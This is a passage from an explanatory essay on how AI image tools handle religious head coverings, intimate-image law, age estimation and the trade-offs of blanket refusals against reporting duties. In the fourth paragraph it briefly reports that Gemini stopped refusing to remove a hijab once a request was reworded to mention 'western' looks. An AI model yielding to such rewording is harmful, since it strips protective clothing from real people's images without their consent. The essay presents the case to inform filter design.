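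Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) points out that the pictures didn't show real people, so the test doesn't prove that the chatbots would do the same to a real woman's photograph. It does show a gap in a rule that protects only the parts of the body usually covered by a dress. A woman who shows her hair in public loses nothing under that rule, but a woman who always covers her hair loses the protection that matters to her, even if the filter never infers her religion.

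A rule about exposed skin adopts one idea of modesty, in which breasts are private and hair isn't, even when it applies to everyone. The best defense of such a rule is that equal treatment means the same rule for everyone, and that no company can turn every community's idea of modesty into a filter. This is partly right, because a Muslim woman might want to see herself with a new haircut, and a filter that blocked her request because it classified her as Muslim would treat her worse than other users.

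Australian law instead makes the protection depend on the person. Its definition of an intimate image includes a picture of someone without religious or cultural clothing that they consistently wear in public, if people would expect privacy in the circumstances. A filter can't apply this definition to a single photograph, because the photograph doesn't show what the person usually wears in public. The law works through complaints, so the person can supply that information, but only after someone has posted the picture.

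A company could instead refuse to remove any head covering from a photograph of a real person. This would protect people who wear hijabs, turbans or habits without guessing anyone's religion. It would also stop people from removing a baseball cap from a family picture, but that is a small loss compared with the harm to the woman in the politician's post. The company would still have to test reworded requests, since Gemini no longer refused when the request mentioned "western" looks instead of the hijab.

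Leaving out demographic guesses keeps the company from creating sensitive estimates about strangers, prevents wrong gender labels, and stops staff from writing a rule that singles out a race, since the software never reports race. It doesn't guarantee equal results across groups, so the company still has to measure them.

### Why age is the hardest case

A company can often find a rule that protects everyone regardless of gender or religion, but some rules have to treat children and adults differently. Only an adult can agree to appear in a sexual picture, so the same pose can be lawful in one picture and evidence of a serious crime in another. A rule that describes only the conduct can't separate them. Microsoft and Google both dropped gender labels, but Microsoft still supplies age estimates on request and Google still filters pictures of children.

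Without an age estimate, a filter can protect children only by applying the strict rule to everyone. For Sora's original rule, this would have meant refusing to animate any realistic photograph of a person. The table compares this approach with the under-18 classifier for 10,000 photographs, using the error rates from OpenAI's test.

| Share of photographs that show children | Extra adults' photographs refused | Extra children protected | Adults refused per extra child |
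|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9,542 | 4 | More than 2,000 |
| 10% | 8,764 | 21 | About 400 |
| 20% | 7,790 | 43 | About 180 |

Banning the feature for everyone would protect those children and also end the unequal treatment of adults who look young. A racial group whose ages the software underestimates would have no more requests blocked than any other group. But all adults would lose the feature.

The downside is much smaller if the strict rule covers only the most harmful uses. A general image generator can refuse to make sexual pictures from anyone's photograph, so it doesn't need to judge whether the person is 17 or 19 to apply that rule. Age would still affect borderline requests, such as a picture in swimwear. Harmless edits of children's photographs could go ahead. A service that allows adult nudity can't avoid judging age this way.

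A platform that bans all sexual pictures may still need to judge age after blocking them. US law requires online services to report child abuse material to NCMEC when they become aware of it. OpenAI's free moderation model, for example, can score a picture as sexual, which is enough to block it, but can't determine whether it shows a child. Reporting every blocked picture would accuse many adults of a crime and make reports of real abuse harder to find, while reporting none might mean that a child who is still being abused is never found. A trained reviewer can judge age instead of software, but the reviewer also estimates it from appearance.

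Instead of guessing users' ages or treating everyone as a teenager, a company can ask every user for an identity document and rely on the date of birth it records. That would prevent most wrong guesses about adults who write or look like teenagers, but everyone would have to hand over a document, and adults without one couldn't use the service. It also wouldn't establish the age of the woman's nephew in the beach photograph, because he isn't a user.
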